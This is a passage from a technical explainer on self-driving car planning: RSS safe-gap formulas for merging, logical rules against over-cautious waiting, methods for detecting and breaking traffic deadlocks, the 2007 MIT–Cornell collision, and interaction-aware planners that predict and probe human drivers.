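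The RSS formula therefore lets the ego vehicle rely on the driver behind to adjust their speed after a safe cut-in, rather than treating other cars as moving obstacles that will not react. In the worked merge, however, RSS requires a longer gap than the rejected moving-obstacle assumption would. If nobody reacts, the ego vehicle needs 2.5 seconds to reach the speed of the traffic, and the car behind gains 6.25 metres on it in that time. Adding the ego vehicle's 5-metre length gives a minimum gap of 11.25 metres, with no safety margin, compared with 17.1 metres under RSS.

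RSS requires a longer gap because it also allows for the rear driver speeding up before braking and for the ego vehicle staying where it is instead of pulling away. These allowances matter most at low speed. With the example's parameters, RSS requires the longer gap for a car entering from a standstill whenever the traffic is slower than about 13 metres per second (47 kilometres per hour). In faster traffic, it requires the shorter gap because it counts on the other driver braking.

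The paper also warns about extreme settings. A car can't know how hard the one in front is able to brake, so a very large b_max would make the guarantee hold in more cases. But if b_max is infinite, the last term of the formula disappears, and every driver has to treat the car in front as if it were standing still. At 30 metres per second, this raises the following distance in the example from 103 to 159 metres. The paper concludes that this setting "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". In the worked merge, the last term is zero even under moderate settings, because the ego vehicle is standing still.

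RSS avoids worst-case assumptions about hidden vehicles for the same reason. If drivers had to allow for a stationary car hidden by the one in front, they would need a gap of about 45 metres at 30 metres per second, even with braking at 10 metres per second squared, and people commonly leave much less. A car emerging from behind a building could never join the main road if it had to expect traffic at any speed, so RSS lets it assume a maximum speed for vehicles it can't see.

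### Turning patience into a logical rule

The remark about over-cautious lane changes is commentary and isn't in any of the five rules. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) made it a sixth rule in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, using deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. In the version they chose, a car is obligated to bring something about if all of its best available actions guarantee it, and is permitted to do something if it has no obligation to the contrary.

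Their sixth rule from 2020 says that a car wanting to change lanes *should not* wait forever for a perfect gap. They stress that this obligation means an autonomous vehicle must "sometimes force its way". The obligation is hard to reconcile with their version of rule 3, under which a car never drives through the contested area unless it has been granted the right of way. To give a car both obligations, they needed a model with a possible future in which the car goes ahead without the right of way, even though doing so is never its best option at that point. They call this result counter-intuitive.

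Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, changed the wording to say that a car *does not have to* wait forever. In simplified form, the rule is now

P(not deliberately waiting until granted the right of way | wants to change lanes)

where P stands for "it is permitted" and the bar for "given that". They acknowledge that the car may still choose to drive conservatively, depending on how its designers reward it. A permission of this kind can't end a freeze on its own. It removes a reason for waiting, but the planner also needs a cost for delay or some other reason to go.

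Both papers treat waiting for a perfect gap as the same as waiting for another driver to give way, but the worked merge shows the difference. A car waiting for a perfect gap needs 11.25 metres to open up by chance, while a car waiting for right of way needs one driver to brake gently for two seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected only to insisting on a gap that needs nobody's cooperation. Read literally, the sixth rule lets a car go without waiting to be granted right of way, but rule 3 requires that wait. The two rules are compatible only if "granted" is read loosely, for example to mean that the driver behind has left enough room to stop.

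The same logic exposed a safety weakness. Under RSS, each car checks its distance to every other car separately and is responsible only for crashes in which it is involved. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that a driver who brakes repeatedly can make the next car brake too, until a third car runs into the second. In their formalisation, RSS allows a self-driving car to help cause crashes between other cars in this way.

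The objection applies to merging in a full lane, where drivers already follow more closely than the RSS distance. A cut-in that is safe with respect to the first driver may make that driver brake too sharply for the driver behind to stop in time. If they collide, the driver who followed too closely is responsible under RSS. The separate checks also have the practical advantage that they don't conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that each check only limits how hard a car may accelerate, so obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. If a car also had to speed up for someone approaching from behind, the requirements could contradict each other.

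### Right of way that nobody has to give

The rule "Right of way is given, not taken" forbids a waiting driver from taking the right of way but includes no method for getting the other driver to give it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that the rule should continue "and some car is given the right-of-way", because otherwise traffic comes to a standstill. They express the addition as an obligation on the whole group of cars to choose one of its members to go. But this doesn't require any particular driver to brake, and a self-driving car can't fulfil it alone.

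In the original paper, rule 3 mainly restrains the driver who has priority. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to stop. Drivers must also brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road without priority but at a safe distance. A road user can therefore gain the right of way by entering early enough. This doesn't help at the merge in the worked example, because the merging car would have to enter at least 12.1 metres ahead of the next car, and RSS doesn't require anyone to open a gap for a car that is waiting.

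Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018), in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, made a related criticism of the RSS paper's planner. That planner makes a new decision every tenth of a second to correct for errors in its model of other drivers. Naumann et al. accept that this may be enough for small errors. But a mistake about who goes first leads to a completely different future, and they write that the RSS paper does not address this kind of mistake.

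The reply to both criticisms is that RSS limits a planner but does not replace it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the safety constraints for extreme cases and left ordinary driving to a separate policy, which may be learned. That policy picks from about 10,000 manoeuvres that specify, for instance, which car to get in front of and how assertively. They say these manoeuvres are enough to negotiate the right of way.

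Hasuo describes a standard way to arrange this, called the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, designed for comfort and progress as well as safety, drives the car. A decision module monitors the RSS conditions, and if the car is about to violate them, it hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. When the conditions hold again, the advanced controller can take over. The safety proof depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, so the advanced controller can be as complicated as its designers like.

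Naumann and colleagues built a planner of this type and tested it in simulation. The cooperative part planned as if other drivers would also look for a good joint solution, while a parallel check computed the RSS margins 100 times a second and overrode the plan if necessary, usually by braking fully. When two cars met at a narrow stretch of road where neither had priority, planners that predicted constant speed for each other both stopped and stayed there. With the cooperative planner, one car went through first and then the other. When the other driver did not cooperate, the car using the cooperative planner detected this early and yielded.

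The test shows that a planner can settle who goes first under RSS supervision, but it involved only two cars, with no queue behind either. In the worked merge example, RSS lets the ego vehicle probe by edging forward, as long as it can still stop before entering the other lane. RSS permits the merge if a driver responds by slowing down for two seconds. If the driver holds their speed, the safety check blocks every attempt, no matter how well the planner can predict that the driver would brake if necessary.

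### Settings and standards

Engineers can shorten the required gap by changing the parameters. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical test scenarios, attributes the conservative RSS distances mainly to the response time, during which the rear car may accelerate, and to the low minimum braking assumed. The table above supports this, since each of these assumptions adds 3 to 7 metres to the gap.

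However, the response time here is that of the car behind. A computer that reacts quickly lets the ego vehicle follow others more closely, and Naumann and colleagues count on this to leave more room for cooperation. It doesn't reduce the 12.1 metres that a human driver behind the ego vehicle needs. Hasuo's example value of 0.3 seconds would suit the merge example only if a computer were also driving the car behind. *SafeCast* (2025), a model for forecasting traffic, uses 0.8 seconds on highways, which would still require 15.1 metres.

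Fixed values are hard to choose because conditions vary. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat, dry pavement and concludes that few people would want a car that always kept the distance needed in the worst case. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), studies of recorded driving have found that parameters matching average human behaviour may be too lax for bad conditions and still too cautious for normal ones. It therefore proposes using an AI model that interprets images to adapt the safety margins to the scene. SafeCast infers acceleration and braking limits from how nearby vehicles have been moving, partly to reduce excessive caution.

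Hasuo suggests rules that take account of intentions and knowledge, so that other drivers' responsibilities change once they know the ego vehicle's turn signal is on. In the worked merge, the gap would fall from 17.1 to 13.1 metres if a driver who has seen the signal could be trusted not to accelerate. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) instead measures how far a merging car falls short of the desired headway and weighs this within a ranking of rules, so the fixed distance is no longer an absolute condition.

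Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others. The engineering association IEEE has taken up part of this task in its standard 2846. According to IEEE (2022), the standard defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report 5 May 2026* (2026) lists an amendment covering further scenarios and road users, and IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from April 2025 that helps developers apply the standard. The standard's published scope does not mention RSS or any particular distance.

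## When vehicles wait for each other in a circle

A car that RSS holds back at a merge can go once the traffic thins or a driver slows down, but a deadlock doesn't clear this way because each vehicle is waiting for another that is also waiting.

Engineers describe the situation with a wait-for graph, an idea from computer science. Each vehicle is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A is waiting for B to move. If the arrows form a chain, the vehicle at the end isn't waiting for any other, so it can normally go, and the rest can follow one by one. If the arrows form a circle, no vehicle in it can go first, and they are deadlocked. A car behind a broken-down van is blocked but not deadlocked, because the van isn't waiting for the car.

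Computer programs deadlock when each holds something that another needs. *Deadlock Solutions* (2012), a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, lists four responses: design the system so that deadlock is impossible, avoid it while running, detect it and recover, or do nothing if it is too rare to be worth handling. A computer can recover by killing one program and releasing what that program held. The nearest equivalent on a road is to make one car reverse.

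### Two circles

In the four-car deadlock at a right-before-left junction, the cars come from the south, east, north and west, and all want to go straight on. The car from the south is heading north, so it waits for the car from the east, on its right, and so on all the way round:

south → east → north → west → south

Without the car from the west, the waiting cars would form a chain: the car from the south would wait for the car from the east, which would wait for the car from the north. The car from the north would have nobody on its right, so it would go first.

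Suppose all four cars are there, and the driver from the east gives up priority and waves on the car to their left, which is the one from the south. This reverses the arrow between them, so the car from the south is no longer waiting for anyone. It goes first, followed by the cars from the west, the north and finally the east.

Two cars facing each other in a narrow street form the smallest possible circle, in which A waits for B and B waits for A. If they have stopped at opposite ends of the narrow stretch, either can end the deadlock by driving through while the other waits. If both have already driven in, each is blocking road that the other needs, so even if they agree that A should go first, B has to reverse out before A can get through. If a third car has followed B in, it has to reverse before B can.

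### Why identical rules cannot break a tie

Suppose the four cars at the junction run the same deterministic software, so the same inputs always produce the same output. The junction looks the same from all four sides, so the planners receive the same inputs and make the same choice. If they all wait, the situation is still symmetrical a tenth of a second later, and they all wait again. If they all go, they either collide or brake at the same moment and are stuck again.

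*Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) draws the same conclusion from the theory of programs that run at the same time. It cites Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin's 1981 paper on the "dining philosophers", who sit round a table and each need two forks to eat, but share each fork with a neighbour.

In real traffic, one car will always have stopped slightly earlier or closer than the others, but this difference only helps them settle who goes first if they all agree on it. *A-DRIVE* (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022) describes cars that arrive almost together under a first-come, first-served rule. Because of small errors in their positions or clocks, each car may calculate that another arrived first, so they all wait.

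### Fixed orders, arrival times and chance

A fixed order of priority prevents circles if everyone knows it. If the map ranks the roads that meet at a junction, and each car waits only for cars from higher-ranked roads, then every chain of waiting cars leads up the ranking and cannot return to its starting point. Right-before-left provides no such ranking, because each road ranks below the one to its right. With a fixed order, however, cars on the lowest-ranked road may wait a long time in heavy traffic.

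Giving priority by arrival time treats the roads more evenly, but it needs another rule for vehicles that arrive too close together to tell which came first. Engineers can also make the vehicles behave differently from one another. *Distributed Motion Coordination Using Convex Feasible Set Based Model Predictive Control* (2021) deals with vehicles that drive side by side at the same speed and block each other from the lanes they want. It gives them different desired speeds, so that one pulls ahead.

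Pruekprasert and colleagues used random starts to break deadlocks. They simulated four cars at a junction without signals, each using game theory to choose its acceleration ten times a second. A car detects a deadlock when all the cars are stationary and it has predicted their behaviour correctly. If it ranks itself first, or had already detected the deadlock one step earlier, it has a 0.25 probability of moving off, accelerating at 10 metres per second squared.

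The risk is that several cars start at once. If all four cars draw independently, the chance that exactly one starts in a given step is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or 42 per cent. There is a 32 per cent chance that none does and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. The cars keep drawing until at least one starts, so 38 per cent of such deadlocks would end with two or more setting off together. With a starting probability of 0.05 instead of 0.25, this would fall to about 8 per cent, and the average wait would increase by only 0.4 seconds. But these figures assume that each car notices a start before the next draw, a tenth of a second later, when a car accelerating at this rate has moved only 5 centimetres.

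In simulations, four law-abiding cars never collided in 1,000 runs from a standstill or 1,000 with rolling starts. However, the cars could brake at 50 metres per second squared, about five times what tyres can manage on a dry road. A real car that started at the wrong moment would need much more room to stop. The study also doesn't report how often the cars used the random restart, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the restart is safe.

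In one variation, a selfish car that always claimed priority joined three law-abiding ones. The average crossing time from a standstill fell from 5.7 to 5.4 seconds. The paper suggests that the selfish car made the decision easier for the rest, which had to let it go first.

A safer version for real traffic would randomise when a car begins to edge forward, and keep it slow enough to stop if another driver moved too.

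### Clearing a deadlock with messages

If vehicles can exchange messages, they can agree on who goes first before anyone moves. Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, in *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules*, note that RSS can't detect a deadlock because it doesn't consider how the other vehicles interact. Their scheme adds a shared wait-for graph, which the cars rebuild every tenth of a second:

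1. Each car broadcasts its position, speed and intended path.
2. It finds the conflict zones, where its path comes too close to another car's. By default, the car that will arrive first has priority there.
3. It broadcasts its own part of the graph, showing which cars it is yielding to and which are yielding to it.
4. Every car assembles the same complete graph from these parts and searches it for circles.
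5. If there is a circle, the car on it with the earliest average arrival time at its conflict zones becomes the leader and gets priority in all of them. The lower identification number decides a tie.
6. The cars repeat the last step until no circles remain.

All the cars run the same calculation on the same data, so they select the same leader. The RSS part of the scheme keeps every yielding car far enough back to stop before the conflict zone, even if the car with priority stops inside it.

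Khayatian and colleagues tested the deadlock step in simulation with four cars that approached a junction at the same speed and distance, all turning left. Without the step, the cars stopped and stayed there, but with it all four were back at their desired speed of 10 metres per second after 7 seconds. This was a single demonstration, and the paper leaves late messages, cars that can't communicate and cars that send false positions to future work.

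Aoki and Rajkumar, whose laboratory had built the Cadillac that needed help on Interstate 395, also dealt with cars that are physically in each other's way. In A-DRIVE, a car that is waiting or crossing keeps checking for a deadlock, using its map, its sensors and any messages from other cars. Three rules then determine who gives way:

- If some cars register that they are inside the shared stretch of road and others register that they are outside, those outside reverse. This covers a car that has stopped beyond its line because of a positioning error and is in the way without registering it.
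- If all the cars are inside, the one that can yield most easily reverses.
- If all are outside, they compare random numbers.

Comparing the numbers by message avoids the main danger of a random restart, because every car knows the result before it moves. To measure how hard it is to yield, A-DRIVE calculates a cost:

χ = s · D + t · N

D is the distance back to a passing place or to the start of the shared stretch, N is the number of cars behind, and s and t are weights. For illustration, suppose s is 1 per metre and t is 20 per car. Car A is 40 metres from a passing place and has two cars behind it, so its cost is 40 + 40 = 80. Car B is 15 metres from a passing place and has no cars behind it, so its cost is 15. B reverses because its cost is lower.

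Reversing only works if there is room to move. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a method for mobile robots that switches a stuck robot and its neighbours to a joint plan until the standstill clears. The proof that it clears in a finite number of steps requires at least two empty cells in every connected part of the local grid. Cars in a gridlocked junction may not have that much room.

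A car can also request help over its data connection. The Volkswagen patent *Vehicles, methods, computer programs, and apparatuses for resolving a deadlock traffic situation*, by Gonzalez Vazquez, Pfadler and colleagues, describes a car that reports its deadlock to a control centre, where an operator drives it out remotely. The car also sends other connected vehicles instructions on where to queue in the meantime.

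### Clearing a deadlock among human drivers

Most cars on the road can't take part in such an exchange, so A-DRIVE has a second version that relies on sensors alone. Each car turns its yielding cost into a waiting time:

Δ = a · χ + R

Here a is another weight, and R is a random delay that makes cars with equal costs unlikely to reverse at the same time. When its time is up, the car reverses. The sensors can't count a whole queue, so the cost includes only whether anyone is following. In the example, A's cost becomes 60 and B's stays at 15. If a is 0.2 seconds, A waits 12 seconds and B waits 3, each plus the random delay. B reverses first and A drives through, without the cars exchanging any messages.

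Aoki and Rajkumar tested A-DRIVE on a simulated single-track lane between 10 and 100 metres long, with 200 to 800 vehicles an hour in each direction. They compared it with a fixed rule that cars from one direction always had to reverse. The two performed similarly in light traffic, but in heavier traffic A-DRIVE had shorter average and worst-case delays, because the fixed rule made some cars back out several times. The simulated cars used the sensor-only version when messages were lost. All of them were connected and automated, so the test doesn't show how human drivers would respond to a car that waits a few seconds and then backs away. A driver might reverse at the same moment, or pull up behind the car and block its way out.

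Baldini, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Get Stuck*, designed a recovery method for a single car that gets no messages and no cooperation. They use "deadlock" more broadly, for any situation in which the car can't move forward, including a blocked construction zone. The method has three parts:

1. A search algorithm finds a rough path out that the car is physically able to drive, including reversing and sharp steering.
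2. Engineers write the rules in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that must hold over time. Examples are "always keep a safe distance", "stay out of the oncoming lane until it is free" and "eventually leave the deadlock".
3. The controller generates many random variations of the steering and speed commands and simulates where each would take the car. It then chooses commands with a low total cost, which includes a penalty for every broken rule.

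A car can't satisfy the rule about eventually leaving by waiting forever, and the formulas of Maierhofer and colleagues lacked such a condition. The method also penalizes breaking traffic rules rather than forbidding it, so a car can break a minor one if it has no other way out. The weights determine whether it does so only when it should. Baldini and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on one-tenth-scale cars. They assumed that all other vehicles would stay where they were, and left their reactions to the ego vehicle for future work.

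| Method | Needs messages? | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Random restart | No | Others notice a start and brake in time |
| Khayatian and colleagues | Yes | Every car sends accurate data on time |
| A-DRIVE with messages | Yes | All cars follow the same rules |
| A-DRIVE with sensors only | No | The other driver waits longer, then goes |
| Baldini and colleagues | No | Other vehicles stay still |

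### Searching for deadlocks in simulation

Test drives among human drivers may never reveal that two self-driving cars can deadlock, because a human will usually resolve a standoff by going first or giving way. But a robotaxi fleet puts many cars with the same software on the same streets. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for traffic situations in which such cars deadlock.

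The tool starts with a few simulated cars and changes the scenario step by step. It scores each scenario on how many times the cars' paths cross, how close together in time two cars reach the same crossing point, and how slowly they reach it. It then shifts the cars' starting times so that they arrive together, or adds a car whose route crosses more of the others, and keeps the changes that increase conflict.

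The tool detects deadlocks by inferring, from movements alone, which cars are waiting for which others. It draws an arrow from car A to car B if A has been stationary for about 5 seconds and the path A was following before it stopped conflicts with B's predicted path. It reports a deadlock if the arrows form a circle. Cheng and colleagues then checked the recordings by eye.

The tests used two driving systems in the CARLA simulator: Roach, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenCDA, a modular system whose cars exchange messages. The scenarios covered a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. The two baselines were random placement of cars and DoppelTest, an existing tool that looks for safety failures among several self-driving cars. The table gives the average number of deadlocks found over five repetitions, with the number confirmed by eye in brackets.

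| Driving system | STCLocker | DoppelTest | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 65.4 (46.4) | 6.2 (5.0) | 7.6 (5.4) |
| OpenCDA | 122.8 (48.2) | 52.6 (29.2) | 38.0 (21.8) |

Across both systems, STCLocker reported 188.2 deadlocks, against 58.8 for DoppelTest, the better baseline overall. Manual checks confirmed only about half of STCLocker's cases. After those checks, its lead over DoppelTest fell from 3.2 to 2.8 times as many deadlocks. Because STCLocker deliberately steers cars into conflict, the counts don't indicate how often deadlocks occur in normal traffic.

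The confirmed numbers of deadlocks for Roach and OpenCDA are almost the same, at 46.4 and 48.2. They don't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that Roach cooperates better, which is based on the tool reporting far fewer deadlocks for Roach. They also show that exchanging messages isn't enough to prevent deadlocks. In one OpenCDA case at the merge, a car slowed down to join behind another, which was slowing down to avoid it, and both stopped.

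Cheng and colleagues tried replacing the wait-for graph with a timer that reported any car stationary for too long. Only 46 per cent of the timer's reports for Roach and 20 per cent for OpenCDA were real deadlocks, compared with 68 and 40 per cent using the graph. A car that starts a recovery manoeuvre whenever it has waited too long will often do so when there is no deadlock.

### When the stalled car moves again

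A mistaken recovery contributed to one of the first collisions between full-sized self-driving cars. On 3 November 2007, eleven self-driving cars shared a closed course in California with human-driven cars in the Urban Challenge, a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's car, Talos, collided with Cornell's, Skynet. The two teams compared their logs and published a joint account, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008).

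Skynet was turning at a junction near concrete barriers when a sensor-processing error produced a false obstacle, and it braked hard. The obstacle disappeared after about 2 seconds, but by then the planner had marked the lane as blocked and started its recovery procedure, which relaxed one constraint after another. Skynet reversed towards the stop line, tried the turn again while ignoring small obstacles, and stopped. It then dropped the lane-boundary constraint but still found no path. Its programmers had ruled out a second reversal to keep it from going back and forth forever, so it started a timer and waited.

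Talos came up from behind. A software bug had made the lane 3 metres too wide on its map, so it drove past the DARPA car following Skynet instead of queuing. It stopped at the line, detected no traffic coming from the left and planned a path round Skynet. As it pulled alongside, a small change in the sensor data made Skynet's planner accept the turn again, and Skynet set off. Talos turned right to enter its lane, and the two collided while Talos was moving at about 1.5 metres per second. Both cars suffered only scrapes and finished the race.

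Skynet had stopped because its planner found no path past the barriers, not because it was waiting for Talos, so the cars were not in a deadlock. They crashed because Talos's software classed anything slower than 3 metres per second as static, to avoid mistaking walls for moving cars, and Skynet was moving at half that speed. This was the moving-obstacle assumption with a predicted speed of zero. Skynet disregarded Talos because it was outside the lane, and began tracking it as a moving object only a second before the impact.

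Fletcher and colleagues write that Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still. Baldini and colleagues' recovery method also assumes that other vehicles stay still, so a car using it would need a separate check for vehicles that start to move.

Half an hour before the crash, Talos had the kind of near miss that random restarts can cause. It was waiting at a stop line for another competitor, Odin, which then stopped too. Since nothing was approaching any more, Talos set off, but so did Odin, and Talos had to brake and swerve hard to the left.

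DARPA's human drivers were more careful around stationary robots. When Skynet had stopped in the oncoming lane earlier in the race, one of them drove onto the kerb to get past it, although there was enough room on the road. Fletcher and colleagues observe that people prefer not to cross in front of an occupied car even when it is standing still. They suggest that planners also avoid the area in front of a stationary car unless they have other information about what it will do. However, a cautious car behind Skynet might have had to wait several minutes, because Skynet's timer was set to run that long before resetting the car's map.

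## Planning on how other drivers will respond

Talos hit Skynet partly because its planner assumed that a slow car would stay put. An interaction-aware planner instead predicts how nearby drivers would react to each move the ego vehicle could make, and evaluates the move by the result. At the end of a merging lane, it can consider a gap that is still too short, because the driver behind the gap may slow down once the car starts to pull in.

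Much of the research builds on a method from the University of California, Berkeley. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) aims to make the car account for its own effect on people when it plans.

### One optimisation inside another

Before the car drives anywhere, the engineers learn a reward function for human drivers from driving data. It gives every course of action a score, which is higher the more a driver would prefer that action. On the road, the planner repeats these steps:

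1. It takes a candidate plan for the ego vehicle's next few moments.
2. It computes which actions would give the other driver the highest reward if the ego vehicle carried out that plan.
3. It scores the plan with the ego vehicle's own reward function, assuming that the driver replies in this way.
4. It adjusts the plan to raise the score and returns to step 2, until small changes no longer help.
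5. The car carries out the first step of the plan, measures everyone's position again and starts over.

In symbols, the planner solves

u_H\*(x, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R\* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R))

- x is the current position, speed and heading of both cars.
- u_R and u_H are the steering and acceleration commands of the ego vehicle and the human driver over the planning period.
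- R_R and R_H are their rewards.
- "arg max" means the choice that makes the expression largest.

When the self-driving car optimises its planned actions, u_R, it predicts the other driver's best response, u_H\*, to each plan it considers. If it treated the other driver as a moving obstacle, it would predict the same path whatever it planned to do.

A merging example with made-up rewards shows the difference. The self-driving car can wait or pull in, and the driver behind the gap can keep their speed or slow down.

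| | Driver holds speed | Driver slows |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle waits | ego 0, driver 10 | ego 0, driver 7 |
| Ego vehicle pulls in | ego −50, driver −50 | ego 8, driver 6 |

The driver's best reply is to hold speed if the ego vehicle waits and to slow down if it pulls in. A planner that predicts these replies scores waiting at 0 and pulling in at 8, so it pulls in. A planner that makes the moving-obstacle assumption predicts that the driver will hold speed in either case, so it scores pulling in at −50 and waits.

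In reality the driver is also guessing what the ego vehicle will do, so this is a game in which both sides reason about each other. Solving such a game takes too long for a moving car, and people don't solve one every time they change lanes. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the simplification as a leader–follower game (a Stackelberg game in economics). The ego vehicle leads by choosing a plan, and the driver follows by choosing the best reply to it. This assumes the driver knows the plan in advance, though a real driver can only guess it from the car's movements. The researchers justify the assumption by arguing that the planning period is short enough for a driver to guess well.

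To adjust a plan, the planner needs to know how the ego vehicle's reward changes when the plan changes slightly:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H\*/∂u_R)

The term ∂R_R/∂u_R is the direct effect, such as the time the ego vehicle saves by accelerating. The product is the effect through the other driver, or how much the driver's reply changes multiplied by what that change is worth to the ego vehicle. The moving-obstacle assumption amounts to setting ∂u_H\*/∂u_R to zero, which leaves only the direct effect.

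The planner can calculate the change in the reply without solving the driver's problem again for every small adjustment. At the driver's best reply, the slope of the driver's reward, ∂R_H/∂u_H, is zero. It must still be zero at the new best reply after the plan has changed, which gives

∂u_H\*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The other driver's response changes a lot when the self-driving car's move strongly affects what that driver wants to do and the driver loses little by choosing a slightly different action. Because the method improves a plan in small steps, it can miss a better plan that is very different from the one it started with.

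The driver's reward, R_H, is a weighted sum of features such as speed, distance from the edge of the road and distance from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights that make recordings of human driving most probable. It assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R_H), so drivers mostly choose well, sometimes make small mistakes and rarely make large ones. The recordings came from a simulator in which a person drove among automated cars that followed precomputed routes. They therefore show how people avoid cars that don't react, but not how two drivers settle who goes first.

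### What the cars did in the simulator

The Berkeley team tested the planner with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator with an overhead view of the road. In three scenes, the team added a term that rewarded the self-driving car for having a particular effect on the driver, and compared the results with those from the same car without that term.

- To make the driver slow down, the ego vehicle moved in front of them. Drivers went significantly slower than in the comparison runs.
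- To make the driver change lanes, it blocked two lanes at once, and drivers moved over in the intended direction.
- To make the driver go first at a junction, it backed up slightly, and significantly more drivers crossed before it.

The engineers had specified the effect they wanted, but nobody had programmed reversing as a signal. In the driver model, reward falls when another car is close, so crossing becomes more attractive when the car backs away. Sadigh and colleagues also report that the car would merge in front of a driver to reach its own goal faster, even without any reward for influencing the driver. The real drivers reacted in the predicted direction, but their responses didn't match the model exactly.

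Backing up could also end a standoff at a junction by making it obvious that the self-driving car is giving way. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended this work and reported that its planner was more efficient than one that treated the other driver as a moving obstacle.

### Keeping a belief about the driver

The planner described so far uses one reward function for everybody. In the merge example, it expects every driver to slow down, and if the driver is looking at a phone instead, the outcome is −50. One remedy is to keep a belief, which is a set of probabilities for something the planner cannot see, such as whether this driver means to yield. The planner updates it by Bayes' rule:

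new belief in a driver type ∝ old belief × probability that this type would do what the driver just did

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The planner divides the results by their sum so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the planner starts with a 40 per cent belief that the driver behind the gap is willing to yield. The ego vehicle edges towards the lane for half a second. In that time, a willing driver would visibly slow down with probability 0.8. An unwilling driver would do so with probability 0.1, for some unrelated reason. If the driver slows, the belief that they are willing rises to

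0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84

If the driver doesn't slow, it falls to

0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.13

With the rewards from the table, pulling in has an expected reward of 8p − 50(1 − p), where p is the probability that the driver lets the car in. This is better than waiting if p is above 0.86, so one sign of slowing is not quite enough. If the driver also slows during the next half-second, p rises to 0.98 and the ego vehicle pulls in. This update makes the planner overconfident because it treats the two observations as independent. A driver who is slowing for an unrelated reason will probably still be slowing half a second later.

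A planner can also take into account what it will learn later. The mathematical framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which covers decisions that depend on facts the decision-maker cannot observe directly. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) explains that exact solutions take a lot of computing, so planners usually build a search tree of possible future beliefs, starting from the current one. With three possible moves and two possible observations every half-second, a tree that looks 5 seconds ahead has 6¹⁰ branches, or about 60 million.

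Hubmann, Schulz and colleagues applied belief planning to merging in *A Belief State Planner for Interactive Merge Maneuvers in Congested Traffic* (2018). A car using a belief planner can move up to the lane, watch whether the next driver lets it in, and try the driver behind if not.

### Probing to find out

What the planner learns depends on what the ego vehicle does. In the example, suppose the car waits instead of edging forward. A willing driver has little reason to slow for a stationary car, so the probability of slowing might be 0.15 for a willing driver and 0.10 for an unwilling one. The estimated probability that the driver is willing would then rise from 40 per cent to only 50 per cent if the driver slowed, and fall to 39 per cent in the more likely case that the driver did not. A frozen car can therefore be passed by a whole queue while its planner learns almost nothing about which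 drivers would have let it in.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, made learning part of the car's reward:

r = H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ · r_goal

H(b), the entropy of the belief, measures the planner's uncertainty. For two driver types, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when the planner is certain. H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) is the information gained in one step. The term r_goal covers safety and progress, and λ sets its weight. In the example, edging forward gains 0.39 bits on average, while waiting gains 0.004.

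Their planner distinguished attentive from distracted drivers. They tested it in the simulator with eight people aged 21 to 26, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone. In one version, the self-driving car tested whether the driver was paying attention by moving towards their lane, braking in front of them or edging into a junction. In the other, it updated its estimate of the driver's attention as it drove, but didn't act to learn more.

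The probing version judged both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately. Averaged over both versions, the planner's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 66 per cent for attentive drivers and 34 per cent for distracted ones. The gap is modest, but the averages include the start of each run, when the planner had little evidence. The car also acted on what it learned. When drivers were distracted, it moved back into its own lane on the motorway, and at the junction it stopped and even backed up to make room.

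The test favoured the planner because the drivers all belonged to one of the two types it could recognise. In some runs, the car's basic trade-off between safety and progress brought it dangerously close to the human's car, and there were collisions. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people accept being probed, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

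A reward for information can also make a car probe other drivers when it doesn't need to know how they would respond. For example, it might brake only to test whether the driver behind is paying attention, and that driver could reasonably object. Later planners are designed to stop probing once it is no longer useful.

### Predictions that depend on the plan

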